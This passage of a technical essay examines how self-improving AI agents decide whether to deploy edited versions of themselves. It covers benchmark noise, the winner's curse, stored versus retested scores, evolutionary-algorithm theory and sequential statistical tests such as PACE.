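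A larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people checked for solvability, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 8.2 points. The gain was smaller, 5.3 points, on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, where the same agent scored 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%.

### SkillNEO's two rules

*SkillNEO* separates deployment from search most explicitly. It evolves a *skill bundle*, a set of written instructions, scripts and other files that help an agent with one task. Each generation has six new versions. The system runs each of them once, gives the top three two more runs, and runs the incumbent three times for comparison. Two rules then apply:

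- **Deployment:** the best new version replaces the incumbent if its average reward is higher by more than a set margin. Under the stricter setting, it must also beat the average of all the runs so far for both the incumbent and the original bundle. If rewards tie, a much larger share of passed checks can decide.
- **Parents:** the top three new versions are normally the ones that the system edits next, even if all three score below the incumbent.

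This amounts to plus selection for deployment and comma selection for search. When every version in a generation scores below the incumbent, the search can also go back to older versions, which happened nine times across seven tasks.

A task on detecting gravitational waves shows why a weak version can be worth editing. A fourth-generation version passed eight of the nine checks in every run but received a reward of zero, because it used a frequency cutoff of 15 Hz in a search that needed 20 Hz. Three saved versions had higher rewards, so a rule that kept the best three overall would have dropped it. SkillNEO edited it instead. The next version put the two settings side by side in the instructions and passed every check in all three runs. A reward that gave partial credit might also have saved the weak version, since some local optima result from how versions are scored.

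With GPT-5.4 Mini used throughout, the average reward on 86 tasks rose from 49.1% to 66.4%. The whole gain came from the 41 tasks whose bundles changed, where the average rose from 31.5% to 67.8%, while the other 45 kept their original bundles. The final scores for the changed bundles come from fresh runs, so they exclude the luck that helped a version get selected. But SkillNEO developed each bundle on the same task and input files used in the final test, so the result provides little evidence about whether a bundle for analysing one sales spreadsheet would help with another.

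Lower-scoring versions contributed to the final bundles. The searches edited 163 versions that scored below the incumbent, and 45 of them had a descendant that the system later deployed. Of the 29 tasks on which the final reward improved, 16 had such a version among the final bundle's ancestors. As with the two dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine, these histories don't show whether another route would have worked as well. A search that edited only the incumbent might have matched these results with the same budget, which can be up to 78 runs per task. *SkillNEO* acknowledges that nobody has run this comparison, and cites Chang and Chen (2026), in which a single lineage of prompts was competitive with more elaborate searches.

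*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) compares a simple loop with GEPA, which develops several lines of prompts and can merge them, on matched budgets. In the loop, a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions in eight steps, keeping a revision if its score on a development set did not drop. This is close to greedy acceptance. When the starting instructions contained one harmful rule, the loop gained 14.5 points on held-out questions and GEPA gained 14.4. When they contained no such rule, neither method helped. One edit was enough to remove the harmful rule, so there was no local optimum to escape and a wider search could add little. With only eight runs of the loop and four of GEPA, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

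### What the logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine show

All this work is about choosing which version to edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that the editing itself has received little attention, since each edit usually responds to one agent's failure on one task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs let He check how good the edits were before any selection.

The SWE-bench logs cover three runs of 80 rounds each: the full system, a version in which the initial agent edits all its descendants, and the version without an archive. On average, an edit barely changed the score.

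| Run | Mean change in score per edit | Standard deviation | Best score reached | Median best score in simulation (5th to 95th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | +1.1 points | 7.2 | 50% | 51% (37% to 65%) |
| Fixed editor | −0.7 points | 6.9 | 39% | 44% (31% to 59%) |
| No archive | +0.1 points | 3.3 | 23% | 24% (23% to 27%) |

In the full system, a typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the standard error of the mean is about 1.2 points, so the mean change of +1.1 points is compatible with zero. The true mean may be slightly higher than measured, because the system selects parents with high scores more often, and some of those scores were high partly by chance.

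The edits didn't seem to fix the failures that prompted them, either. The system usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random, and a reasoning model reads the log and proposes a change. If the log guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits on both benchmarks, the children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the others, a difference well within chance. The edits may still be useful, because the system requests general improvements, and a change that helped equally with every failure would produce the same result in this test.

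In the run without an archive, where edits were not selected, the score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3%. According to simulations by He, a run this flat would be unlikely if edits raised the score by more than about half a point on average, though smaller average gains remain possible.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of all three runs. Each simulated edit had a random effect that averaged zero, with the spread estimated from the logs. The simulation also used the measured noise, the share of edits that produced a working agent, and the system's rules for choosing parents. In 2,000 simulated runs of the full system, the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection alone is therefore enough to produce a rise from 20% to 50%, even when the average edit brings no improvement.

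The simulation shows that this mechanism could have caused the result, but not that it did. Its settings came from the same logs that it reproduces, and the range of 37% to 65% is so wide that edits with a small positive average effect would fit as well. The match for the run without an archive is weak evidence, because the estimated spread there was zero. The simulated edits therefore had no effect, which made a flat result almost inevitable.

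The logs also contain evidence that the full system outperformed the fixed editor because more of its edits left a working agent, which gave selection more candidates to choose from. Edits left a working agent 49% of the time when agents edited themselves, and 33% when the initial agent did all the editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit self-improvement for the full system's lead, since better agents should write better edits, but edits by better agents didn't raise scores by more.

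### How to read a best-so-far curve

Papers on self-improving systems often plot the highest score found up to each round. This curve can't fall, and it will usually rise if the new versions differ, even when the typical edit is poor. In the full system's run, 80 attempts at a 49% success rate give about 39 working agents. Suppose all of them came directly from the initial agent, through edits whose real effects average zero with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as in the simulation. The best of the 39 would typically be about 2.15 standard deviations above the average, which would raise the curve from 20% to about 34%. Making further edits to the best agents would raise it more.

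A plot of the best score so far can rise even when the edits lower the score on average. In another of He's experiments, Qwen3-4B revised a sound set of instructions 27 times, each time after seeing one of its own mistakes. The revisions lowered the score by 19 points on average, often because they dropped or altered the line that specified the answer format. But four of the 27 scored higher than the original, so the plot would have risen.

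A rising curve is therefore compatible with three situations. The edits may be good on average. They may be a mix of good and bad from which selection picks the good ones, so the deployed agent actually improves. Or all the versions may be equally good, and the curve rises only because selection keeps lucky scores.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Darwin Gödel Machine's higher score, because the evolved agent also did better in other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the initial agent solved 19.0%. The agent's true performance therefore rose, even if its edits did not help on average.

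A plot should also show the average score of new versions before the gate discards any, so that readers can distinguish good edits from good selection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues include a related line, the average score of all working agents in the archive. A control run with uninformative feedback would also help. In an experiment by Melcer and colleagues (2025), prompt optimisation worked about as well when the feedback was deliberately wrong.

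## How noise in the score breaks the guarantee

Selection can keep lucky scores because a score is a measurement, and chance affects it through the agent's own randomness and the choice of evaluation tasks.

Suppose an agent always solves 40 of the 100 tasks in its evaluation set, never solves 20, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. Its average score is 60%. Only the results on the 40 uncertain tasks vary between runs, and the number solved has a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½), or about 3.2. Suppose also that the builders drew the 100 tasks at random from a large pool with the same mix. Another draw might have contained 45 tasks that the agent always solves, or 35. This variation in the choice of tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(10 + 14) = √24, or about 4.9 points.

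The total would be the same for any other mix that averages 60%, because the score of an agent with true performance p that runs once on each of N tasks has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The mix only determines how much of this comes from each source. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources prediction noise and data noise, and notes that averaging over repeated runs shrinks only the prediction noise. In the example, ten runs of every task would cut the total from 4.9 to 3.9 points, and a thousand runs would still leave 3.7, which only more tasks can reduce.

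### How much agents vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run noise on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified by running three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each. (Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output.) The best of ten identical runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. On 100 such tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

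Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, although the model should then always pick the most likely token (a word or part of a word). Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change a token, and a single different token can change the result. On a task from Django, a web framework, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. The next word was "search" in one run and "check" in the other. Their first commands differed, and only one run solved the task.

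Newer models' scores also vary between runs, some more than others. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 web applications, the overall grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. The gaps between model tiers were 0.05 or more. These standard deviations are rough estimates because each model was run only three times.

### The chance of a false acceptance

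Greedy acceptance compares two noisy measurements. Let X be the number of tasks that the new version solves and Y the number that the incumbent solves, out of N tasks each. If all the results are independent, the difference X − Y has

mean = N(p_new − p_inc)

variance = N p_new(1 − p_new) + N p_inc(1 − p_inc)

The new version wins if X − Y is at least 1. By the normal approximation, the probability of this is

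P(new version wins) ≈ 1 − Φ((½ − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the ½ allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers.

Suppose the incumbent has a true performance of 60% and both versions are scored on 100 tasks. If the new version is exactly as good, the difference between its score and the incumbent's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √48, or 6.9 tasks. The new version scores higher 47% of the time, scores lower 47% of the time and ties otherwise. If it is truly 3 points worse, the mean difference is −3 tasks and the standard deviation is 7.0, so it still scores higher 31% of the time.

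| True performance of the new version | Wins on 100 tasks | Wins on 400 tasks | Wins on 1,600 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 22% | 7% | under 1% |
| 57% | 31% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% (same as the incumbent) | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| 63% | 64% | 80% | 96% |

A larger evaluation set protects against worse versions but not against equal ones. As the set grows, ties become rarer, so an equal version's chance of winning rises towards 50%. Replacing the incumbent with an equal version doesn't lower true performance, but the system then reports an improvement that never happened, and the prompt may be longer without any benefit.

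The proposer also affects how often an accepted version is actually better. Suppose one proposal in five is 3 points better than the incumbent and the other four are 3 points worse. Out of 100 proposals tested on 100 tasks, the gate accepts about 13 of the 20 good ones and 25 of the 80 bad ones. Two thirds of the accepted versions are then worse than the incumbent they replaced, even though each one scored higher.

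These figures assume that the two versions' results are independent, but in practice both versions usually run on the same tasks. Both tend to fail the hard tasks, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The paired tests in the next section make use of this. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference is about half what it would be if the results were independent. With half the variance, the version that is 3 points worse wins 24% of the time instead of 31%. An equally good version still wins 46% of the time.

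### Why the winning score is too high

The more versions a gate compares, the luckier the winner is likely to be. Suppose 20 versions all have a true performance of 60%, and each runs on 100 tasks with independent results. The probability that one score lies less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), so the probability that all 20 do is Φ(x)^20. This reaches one half at x = 1.82, and the average of the highest score is slightly further out, at 1.87. Since one standard deviation is 4.9 points, the winner's expected score is

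60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The best of five such versions would average about 66%, and the best of 100 about 72%. This inflation is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. When all the versions run on the same tasks, they share part of the luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which version wins. With the reduced variance that Wang found, the best of 20 would average between 66% and 67%.

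The same inflation can enter published results. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RiseHarness, a system that revises the harness of an agent working in a terminal. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it adopted four changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the search had not used, the four successive versions scored 77.8%, 77.8%, 79.5% and 75.3%, compared with 72.2% for the original harness. The main results table lists the highest score, a gain of 7.3 points. The paper also reports the score of the last version, which the search selected, and anyone who deployed that version would have gained only 3.1 points.

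If the versions really differ in quality, a high score is partly merit and partly luck. Suppose the true performance of new versions is normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation τ, and the score adds noise with standard deviation σ. The expected true performance of a version that scored S is then

E[J | S] = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (S − m)

Suppose new versions average 58%, with a standard deviation of 3 points in true performance and 4.9 points in noise. True performance then accounts for 9/33 of the variance in scores, so on average only about a quarter of a version's lead over the average is real. A version that scored 70% has an expected true performance of 61%, which is also its expected score on a fresh set of tasks. The score drops even though the version hasn't changed. This is called *regression to the mean*, and a team that doesn't expect it may waste time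 looking for a fault in the agent.

In the same example, a version that scored 64% has an expected true performance of 59.6%. If the incumbent's true performance is 60%, replacing it with this version appears to gain four points but loses 0.4 points on average.

Retesting on the same tasks removes only the luck of the previous run, so a version whose edits happen to suit those tasks will score well again.

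### A stored score or a fresh one

If the gate reuses the deployed version's stored score, the recorded score still cannot fall. But true performance can fall at any replacement, because a worse version can win with a lucky score, which then remains the minimum for every later version.

Suppose the incumbent's true performance is 60% but its recorded score is 69%, as with the best of 20 equally good versions. The table shows the probability that a new version replaces it, again assuming 100 tasks with independent results.

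| True performance of the new version | Against the stored 69% | Against a fresh retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | under 1% | 31% |
| 60% | 3% | 47% |
| 65% | 17% | 74% |
| 70% | 54% | 92% |

With the stored score, the gate rejects a version that is 10 points better almost half the time. Retesting the incumbent stops a lucky past score from blocking better versions. However, it requires an extra evaluation in every round, the recorded score can fall, and a good incumbent has to pass a new test each time. An incumbent that is 5 points better than every challenger has a 22% chance of losing each comparison, so it has only a 9% chance of lasting ten rounds.

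The two policies also differ in how often the system changes. If 100 new versions arrive one at a time and all are exactly as good as the original, the deployed version is replaced about four times with a stored score and about 47 times with retesting. Replacements are rare with a stored score because the k-th score in a series has about a 1/k chance of being the highest so far.

A stored score that is too high by luck also blocks worse versions. Suppose every new version is 3 points worse than the one it was made from. With retesting, 31% of new versions win, so true performance keeps falling by about 0.9 points per round. If the original instead has a stored score of 60%, the first worse version to win typically records about 63%. The version made from it has a true performance of 54% and only a 3% chance of beating that recorded score.

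Self-Harness retests the incumbent in every round, while RiseHarness by default compares new versions with the incumbent's stored runs and offers a fresh retest as an option. RiseHarness runs each version four times on each of 100 tasks and adopts the new one if it passes more runs in total. In one decision, with the model GPT-6-sol, the incumbent had passed 201 of 400 runs and the new version passed 222. Run-to-run luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the incumbent got the same result in all four runs on 80 of the 100 tasks.

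But 15 of the incumbent's runs failed with a runtime error, compared with 2 of the new version's. The new harness may really crash less often, since one of the changes adopted for this model recovers lost terminal sessions. If the incumbent's runs were stored, the servers may also have been less reliable on the day of those runs. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stored baselines are sensitive to this kind of drift, and retesting the incumbent alongside the new version would guard against it.

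The recorded score fell once across the DeepSeek versions. On the development tasks, the original harness passed 227 of 400 runs, and the four successive versions passed 231, 227, 230 and 256. A gate that compared these totals would have rejected the second change, which lowered the total from 231 to 227. Either the gate compared the new version with a retest of the previous one, or the published totals come from later runs. A difference of four runs is well within the noise, so the second change may have done no harm.

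### What evolutionary computation has proved

Theorists who study evolutionary algorithms under noise have usually assumed that the algorithm retests the parent in every round, so that one lucky score doesn't do lasting damage. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) examines what happens without retesting.

The test function, LeadingOnes, takes a string of n bits and counts the ones before the first zero, so 1110111 scores 3. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm copies the parent in each round and flips a few random bits in the copy. It uses greedy acceptance, except that it also accepts a new version that ties with the parent. With some probability, noise flips a random bit in the string just before scoring, without changing the string that the algorithm keeps.

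When a string of 100 bits starts with 90 ones, noise that flips any of those 90 lowers the score, often by a lot. For example, flipping the 41st bit gives a score of 40. The score rises only if noise flips the 91st bit, so noise is 90 times as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

With a stored score, noise that lowers a new version's score usually makes the algorithm reject a good version, which wastes time but loses no progress. Noise that raises a score can leave the parent with a stored score above its true one, but the algorithm can still reach that score by actually flipping the bit that the noise flipped. With retesting, noise can lower the parent's score in any round. If a parent with a true score of 90 is measured at 40, it can lose to a version whose 60th bit is broken, and the true score drops from 90 to 59. Climbing to the top takes on the order of n² rounds, so even rare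 noise has many chances to cause such a drop.

If each round flips exactly one bit and noise strikes with probability q, Antipov and Doerr prove that the algorithm without retesting needs on average at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q))

rounds. This is about 1.4n² when noise affects one evaluation in ten and 6n² when it affects half of them. The growth in n is the same as without noise. With retesting, the limit is far lower. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, showed that the time grows faster than any power of n once the noise probability exceeds the order of log(n)/n². For n = 100 this is about one evaluation in 2,200, although the theory leaves the constant factor open.

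In experiments with 512 bits and noise in about one evaluation in 512, the algorithm without retesting took about 0.86n² rounds, the same as with no noise. With retesting, none of the 128 runs reached the maximum score within 100n² rounds, and their best strings averaged 59% of that score. At the strongest noise level, where noise flips one bit per evaluation on average, the runs with retesting didn't reach 10% of the maximum.

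At that noise level, the algorithm without retesting still finished within the limit in every run but one. In that run, on 256 bits, noise had inflated the parent's stored score by counting three zeros as ones. A new version's true score could match it only if all three became ones. The run eventually finished after 9.1 million rounds.

An older result agrees for OneMax, a simpler function that counts all the ones in a string, wherever they are. In *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013) proved that the same algorithm with a stored score solves OneMax in polynomial time even when noise affects nearly every evaluation. With retesting, it tolerates noise only up to the order of log(n)/n. Their proof also covers the case where noise flips a parent string's only zero during evaluation, so that its stored score is already the maximum. The algorithm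 then makes no real progress until it produces the true optimum and scores it without noise. With 100 bits and noise in half of all evaluations, that takes at most about 540 rounds on average.

In *Local Performance of the (1+1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* (2002), Arnold and Beyer studied overvalued parents in numerical optimisation. They found that without retesting, fewer new versions succeed, but the search makes faster progress. An overvalued parent is harder to beat, so the search also rejects many false improvements.

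If the algorithm does retest, it can run each version several times and average the scores, but averaging too many runs can undo the benefit. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (Qian, Bian and colleagues, 2018) shows this for the LeadingOnes problem, with noise that flips one bit of the n-bit string in every evaluation. With single runs, the time to find the optimum is exponential in n. Averaging about 4n⁴ log(n)/15 runs makes it polynomial, and averaging n⁵ or more makes it exponential again.

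A string of ten bits, scored by the number of ones before its first zero, shows why. Noise flips one random bit each time a string is scored. The optimum, ten ones, is therefore equally likely to score anything from 0 to 9, and averages 4.5. Nine ones followed by a zero usually loses a one too, but one time in ten the noise flips the zero and the string scores 10, so it averages 4.6. With enough runs, the gate measures both averages precisely and reliably selects the wrong string, because averaging removes random error but not bias in the score.

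Noise can even help an algorithm escape local optima. Sudholt gives an example of a rugged function where this happens, because a temporary error in the score lets the algorithm accept a worse solution that it would otherwise reject. In the previous section, the gate blocked a new editing tool because the instructions were still old. Noise might occasionally have let that tool through.

### From bit strings to agents

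Antipov and Doerr expect their result to carry over to other problems, and the argument for it is fairly general. A stored score that is too high does little harm if the proposer can soon produce a version whose true performance is at least that high. This is likely when edits change true performance by more than the noise changes the score.

Some agents may meet this condition. Rong He estimates that in the full Darwin Gödel Machine, the real effects of edits varied more than the noise did, but that in the run without an archive they did not vary at all. In that run, further editing would never have produced a version whose true performance matched a lucky score, so storing such a score would have stopped the search for no good reason.

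Noise is also distributed differently in agents' scores than on LeadingOnes. On LeadingOnes, noise mostly lowers the score and rarely raises it, which makes retesting dangerous and stored scores fairly safe. Bjarnason and colleagues tested whether their agents' scores followed a normal distribution, which is symmetric, and found no significant departure in 11 of 12 configurations. With ten runs each, the test could have missed a moderate skew, but nothing suggests that lucky scores are as rare for agents as they are on LeadingOnes. Lucky incumbents should therefore be more common among agents, and a version whose true score is 69% may be many edits away or may not exist.

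The theory also measures the number of rounds until the search first finds the optimum, however bad the parent is in the meantime. Users care little about this number, because a deployed agent does its work in every round and nobody knows what its optimum would be.

A compromise is to run the new incumbent again after each replacement and store only the fresh score. This removes the luck of the winning run and requires one extra evaluation per replacement instead of one per round. The fresh score can still be too high or too low by chance. If it is too low, a worse version can easily replace the incumbent, so a few fresh runs are safer than one.

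## Requiring evidence before the incumbent is replaced

Greedy acceptance replaces the incumbent whether the new version leads by one task or by twenty. A gate can favour the incumbent by requiring a lead that luck would rarely produce, but a stricter gate also rejects more versions that really are better.

### A fixed margin

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, used its best network so far to generate training games. From time to time, a newer network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than a fixed threshold of 55% of them.

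When two equal networks play 400 games, the newer one wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Requiring more than 220 wins would therefore promote it only about 2% of the time, whereas greedy acceptance would promote it 48% of the time. The margin also blocks most small improvements. A network with a true win rate of 52% passes about 11% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 57% passes about 78%.

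The same 55% threshold would offer much less protection with fewer games. In a 40-game match, an equally strong network would pass 21% of the time.

Its successor, AlphaZero, had no such gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a single network that trains continually and always uses its latest weights to play its training games. A bad update only makes some of those games worse until later updates repair it, whereas a bad update to a deployed agent can also harm its users.

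A more recent method sets the margin from measured noise. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) evolves harnesses, and before each search it runs the unchanged harness several times and records how far apart its scores are. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two attempts at each of 89 tasks, this gap was 3 passes out of 178.

In these coding runs, a new version that leads the incumbent by more than 3 passes can replace it if its token use has grown by no more than 10% plus 25% for each pass of its lead. A lead of 3 passes or fewer doesn't count, so the version must instead use fewer tokens or add a type of component, such as a skill or a subagent, that no accepted edit has touched before. The gate accepted a version that gained 7 passes and used 130% more tokens, but rejected one that gained 3 passes and used 26% more.

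RRSI can also replace the incumbent with a cheaper version that scores lower, as long as its score is within 3 passes of the best so far. This departs from the keep-the-incumbent rule, but the losses can't add up as they could in Sports Agent, because the limit is measured from the best score so far, which never falls.

A measured noise band is better than a guess, but it has no stated error rate, and a band based on a few repeated runs can easily be too narrow. Bjarnason and colleagues measured typical run-to-run noise that would give a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points on 178 attempts. If Terminal-Bench results varied that much, a harness no better than the incumbent would lead it by more than 3 passes about 29% of the time.

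Xia and colleagues also tested their method without its acceptance rules, on a benchmark of legal work. On held-out tasks, the final harness scored 88.7 without the rules and 89.2 with them, a difference too small to show which was better. The difference in token use was much clearer, at 3.59 million per attempt without the rules and 2.42 million with them.

### Comparing the versions task by task

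The noise itself can be reduced by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them one task at a time. Let b be the probability that only the new version solves a task, and c the probability that only the incumbent does. The difference in true performance is b − c, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Over N tasks, the difference in the number solved has

variance = N × (b + c − (b − c)²)

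If two versions each solve 60% of tasks and their results are independent, b and c are both 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On 100 tasks, the variance is 48 and the standard deviation is 6.9 tasks, as in the previous section. But a new version often differs from the incumbent by one edit, so the two usually succeed or fail on the same tasks. If they disagree on only 12% of tasks, the variance falls to 12 and the standard deviation to 3.5 tasks.

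Two comparisons with the same totals can therefore give very different evidence. In both rows below, the new version solves 66 of 100 tasks and the incumbent solves 60.

| Both solve | Only the new version | Only the incumbent | Neither | Chance of a result this good from an equal version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 34 | 1.6% |
| 48 | 18 | 12 | 22 | 18% |

The last column uses McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss because either version is equally likely to win if they are equally good. Six heads in six tosses have a probability of 1/64, while at least 18 heads in 30 tosses are much more likely. A gate that compares only the totals can't distinguish these two results.

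Pairing removes the variation due to task difficulty, but not the variation due to the agent's own randomness. The agent in the previous section had a 50% chance of solving each of 40 of its 100 tasks, so two runs of that same agent would have different results on about 20 tasks.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

McNemar's test needs the number of tasks fixed in advance. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the winner is clear would require fewer tasks, but repeating an ordinary test increases its error rate. A test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each tenth of the data, gives at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant.

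*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) describes a gate with this problem in a game-playing program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The match between the old and new networks ends when the 95% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely above or below 50%, or when it is narrower than 10 percentage points. The paper states that this doesn't give exactly 95% confidence, but describes it as precise enough for choosing which network generates training games.

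PACE, the test that ZayxShawn proposes for self-modifying agents, allows a look after every task. It keeps a running measure of the evidence that the new version is better:

```
evidence = 1
for each task in the evaluation set:
    run both versions
    if only the new version succeeds:  evidence = evidence * 1.5
    if only the incumbent succeeds:    evidence = evidence * 0.5
    if evidence >= 20:  accept the new version and stop
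reject the new version
```

Tasks that both versions solve or both fail leave the evidence unchanged. The numbers come from a betting game in which a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of the current total on the new version whenever only one version solves a task. If the new version is no better, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler should rarely build up a large total.

Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20, while 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. A single loss raises the requirement to ten wins, since nine wins and a loss give only 19.2.

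| Losses | Wins needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 25 |

PACE's test is stricter because it can be stopped at any time. Six wins and no losses, as in the first row of the earlier example, would pass McNemar's test at the 5% level but produce an evidence value of only 11.4 in PACE.

### Why at most 5% of worthless versions pass

Suppose the new version is no better than the incumbent, and let p be the probability that it wins the next disagreement, given everything so far. Then p is at most ½, and the average factor by which the evidence changes is

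1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p ≤ 1

The evidence starts at 1, so its average never exceeds 1, however many tasks the gate uses.

Now freeze the evidence the first time it reaches 20. Freezing multiplies it by exactly 1 from then on, so the average still can't exceed 1. If A is the probability that the gate ever accepts, the frozen evidence is at least 20 with probability A and at least 0 otherwise. Hence

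20 × A ≤ average evidence ≤ 1

and A is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is *Ville's inequality*. For any other error rate α, the gate accepts at 1/α. A measure that averages at most 1 when the new version is no better is called an *e-value*, and it is this property that makes large values rare.

PACE's proof concerns true performance, unlike the proof for the keep-the-incumbent rule. When b is no larger than c, J is no higher for the new version and p is at most ½. But the tasks must be a random sample of those the system will meet, and the new version must not depend on which tasks are in the sample. A proposer that has already learned from the same tasks violates the second requirement.

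The 5% limit also applies to each new version, not to a whole run, so out of 100 worthless versions, up to five could pass on average. If good proposals are rare enough, most accepted versions could still be false acceptances, as with greedy acceptance. The risk for a single version can be well below 5%, though, since with 12 disagreements an equally good version passes less than 1% of the time.

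### What happened when PACE replaced greedy acceptance

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The agents solved school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and a separate language model proposed one edit to their prompt per round. The gate used 40 development tasks. ZayxShawn then audited each accepted edit on another 120 tasks, which neither the proposer nor the gate had access to, and counted the edit as a false acceptance if accuracy on these tasks did not rise.

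In the first experiment, the prompt started with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large and known improvement. The results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the gain:

| Model | Gate | Accepted edits per run | False acceptances | Gain on audit tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 ± 3 points |
| 1.5B | Paired test, fixed size | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 points |
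| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 ± 4 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 points |
| 3B | Paired test, fixed size | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 points |

Greedy acceptance also found the improvement, but then added edits that were useless or harmful. On the 1.5B model, the extra edits did not change the final accuracy. On the 3B model, some runs lost a lot of accuracy, though ZayxShawn points out that a 20-point gap between averages is within the noise for five runs that vary this much.

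The second experiment had no planted improvement, and the agents chose their words partly at random, as deployed agents usually do. Over three runs per model, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit found that 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the smallest model, by about 3 points (standard deviation 7) for the 1.5B model, and not at all for the 3B model. PACE accepted at most one edit across each model's three runs, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started.

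The audit labels are rough. If two prompts give different results on 12 of the 120 audit tasks, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.5 tasks, so an edit that truly adds one point would be labeled false about 40% of the time. The number of changes doesn't depend on the audit, and the contrast between 13 or more changes and almost none is hard to dispute.

It is less clear that the sequential test is responsible, because the paired test of fixed size did just as well in the first experiment and accepted at most two edits in three runs in the second. ZayxShawn claims that the fixed test gets worse with other settings but gives no figures. PACE did use fewer evaluations, with 1,712 task comparisons on the 1.5B model against 2,080 for greedy acceptance. The published algorithm stops early only when it accepts an edit, and one acceptance per run couldn't account for that difference, so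 the program probably also stops early when an edit has little chance of being accepted.

All of these results come from one independent researcher, who tested one model family with one proposer and only prompt edits. Similar results on a second set of maths problems and on science questions show that GSM8K isn't a special case. Nobody has shown the same for a large model that rewrites its own tools, where an edit may help on a few tasks and change nothing on the rest.

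### Improvements that the gate misses

The guarantee covers false acceptances but not missed improvements, so a gate that never accepts anything would satisfy it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests and describes a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources needed for testing.

PACE misses many real improvements when the evaluation set is small. It accepts a new version only once that version has at least eight more wins than losses, which is 20 points on a set of 40 tasks. ZayxShawn reports that PACE found the planted improvement at every error rate from 1% to 10%, but this is a weak test of its sensitivity. The improvement was 57 points, or about 23 more wins than losses on 40 tasks, and even the 1% setting needs only 12 straight wins.

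With a milder harmful instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average, while greedy acceptance gained the full 18 but with 17% false acceptances. Most single edits to a working agent are worth far less than 18 points.

More tasks don't always help either. Because the bet is fixed, the evidence grows in the long run only if the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A version that wins 120 disagreements and loses 80 over 1,000 tasks gains 4 points, a result that chance alone would produce about 0.3% of the time, but the evidence ends at around 0.001. A version that truly wins 60% of disagreements can still pass if it has a lucky streak early, but this happens less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks.

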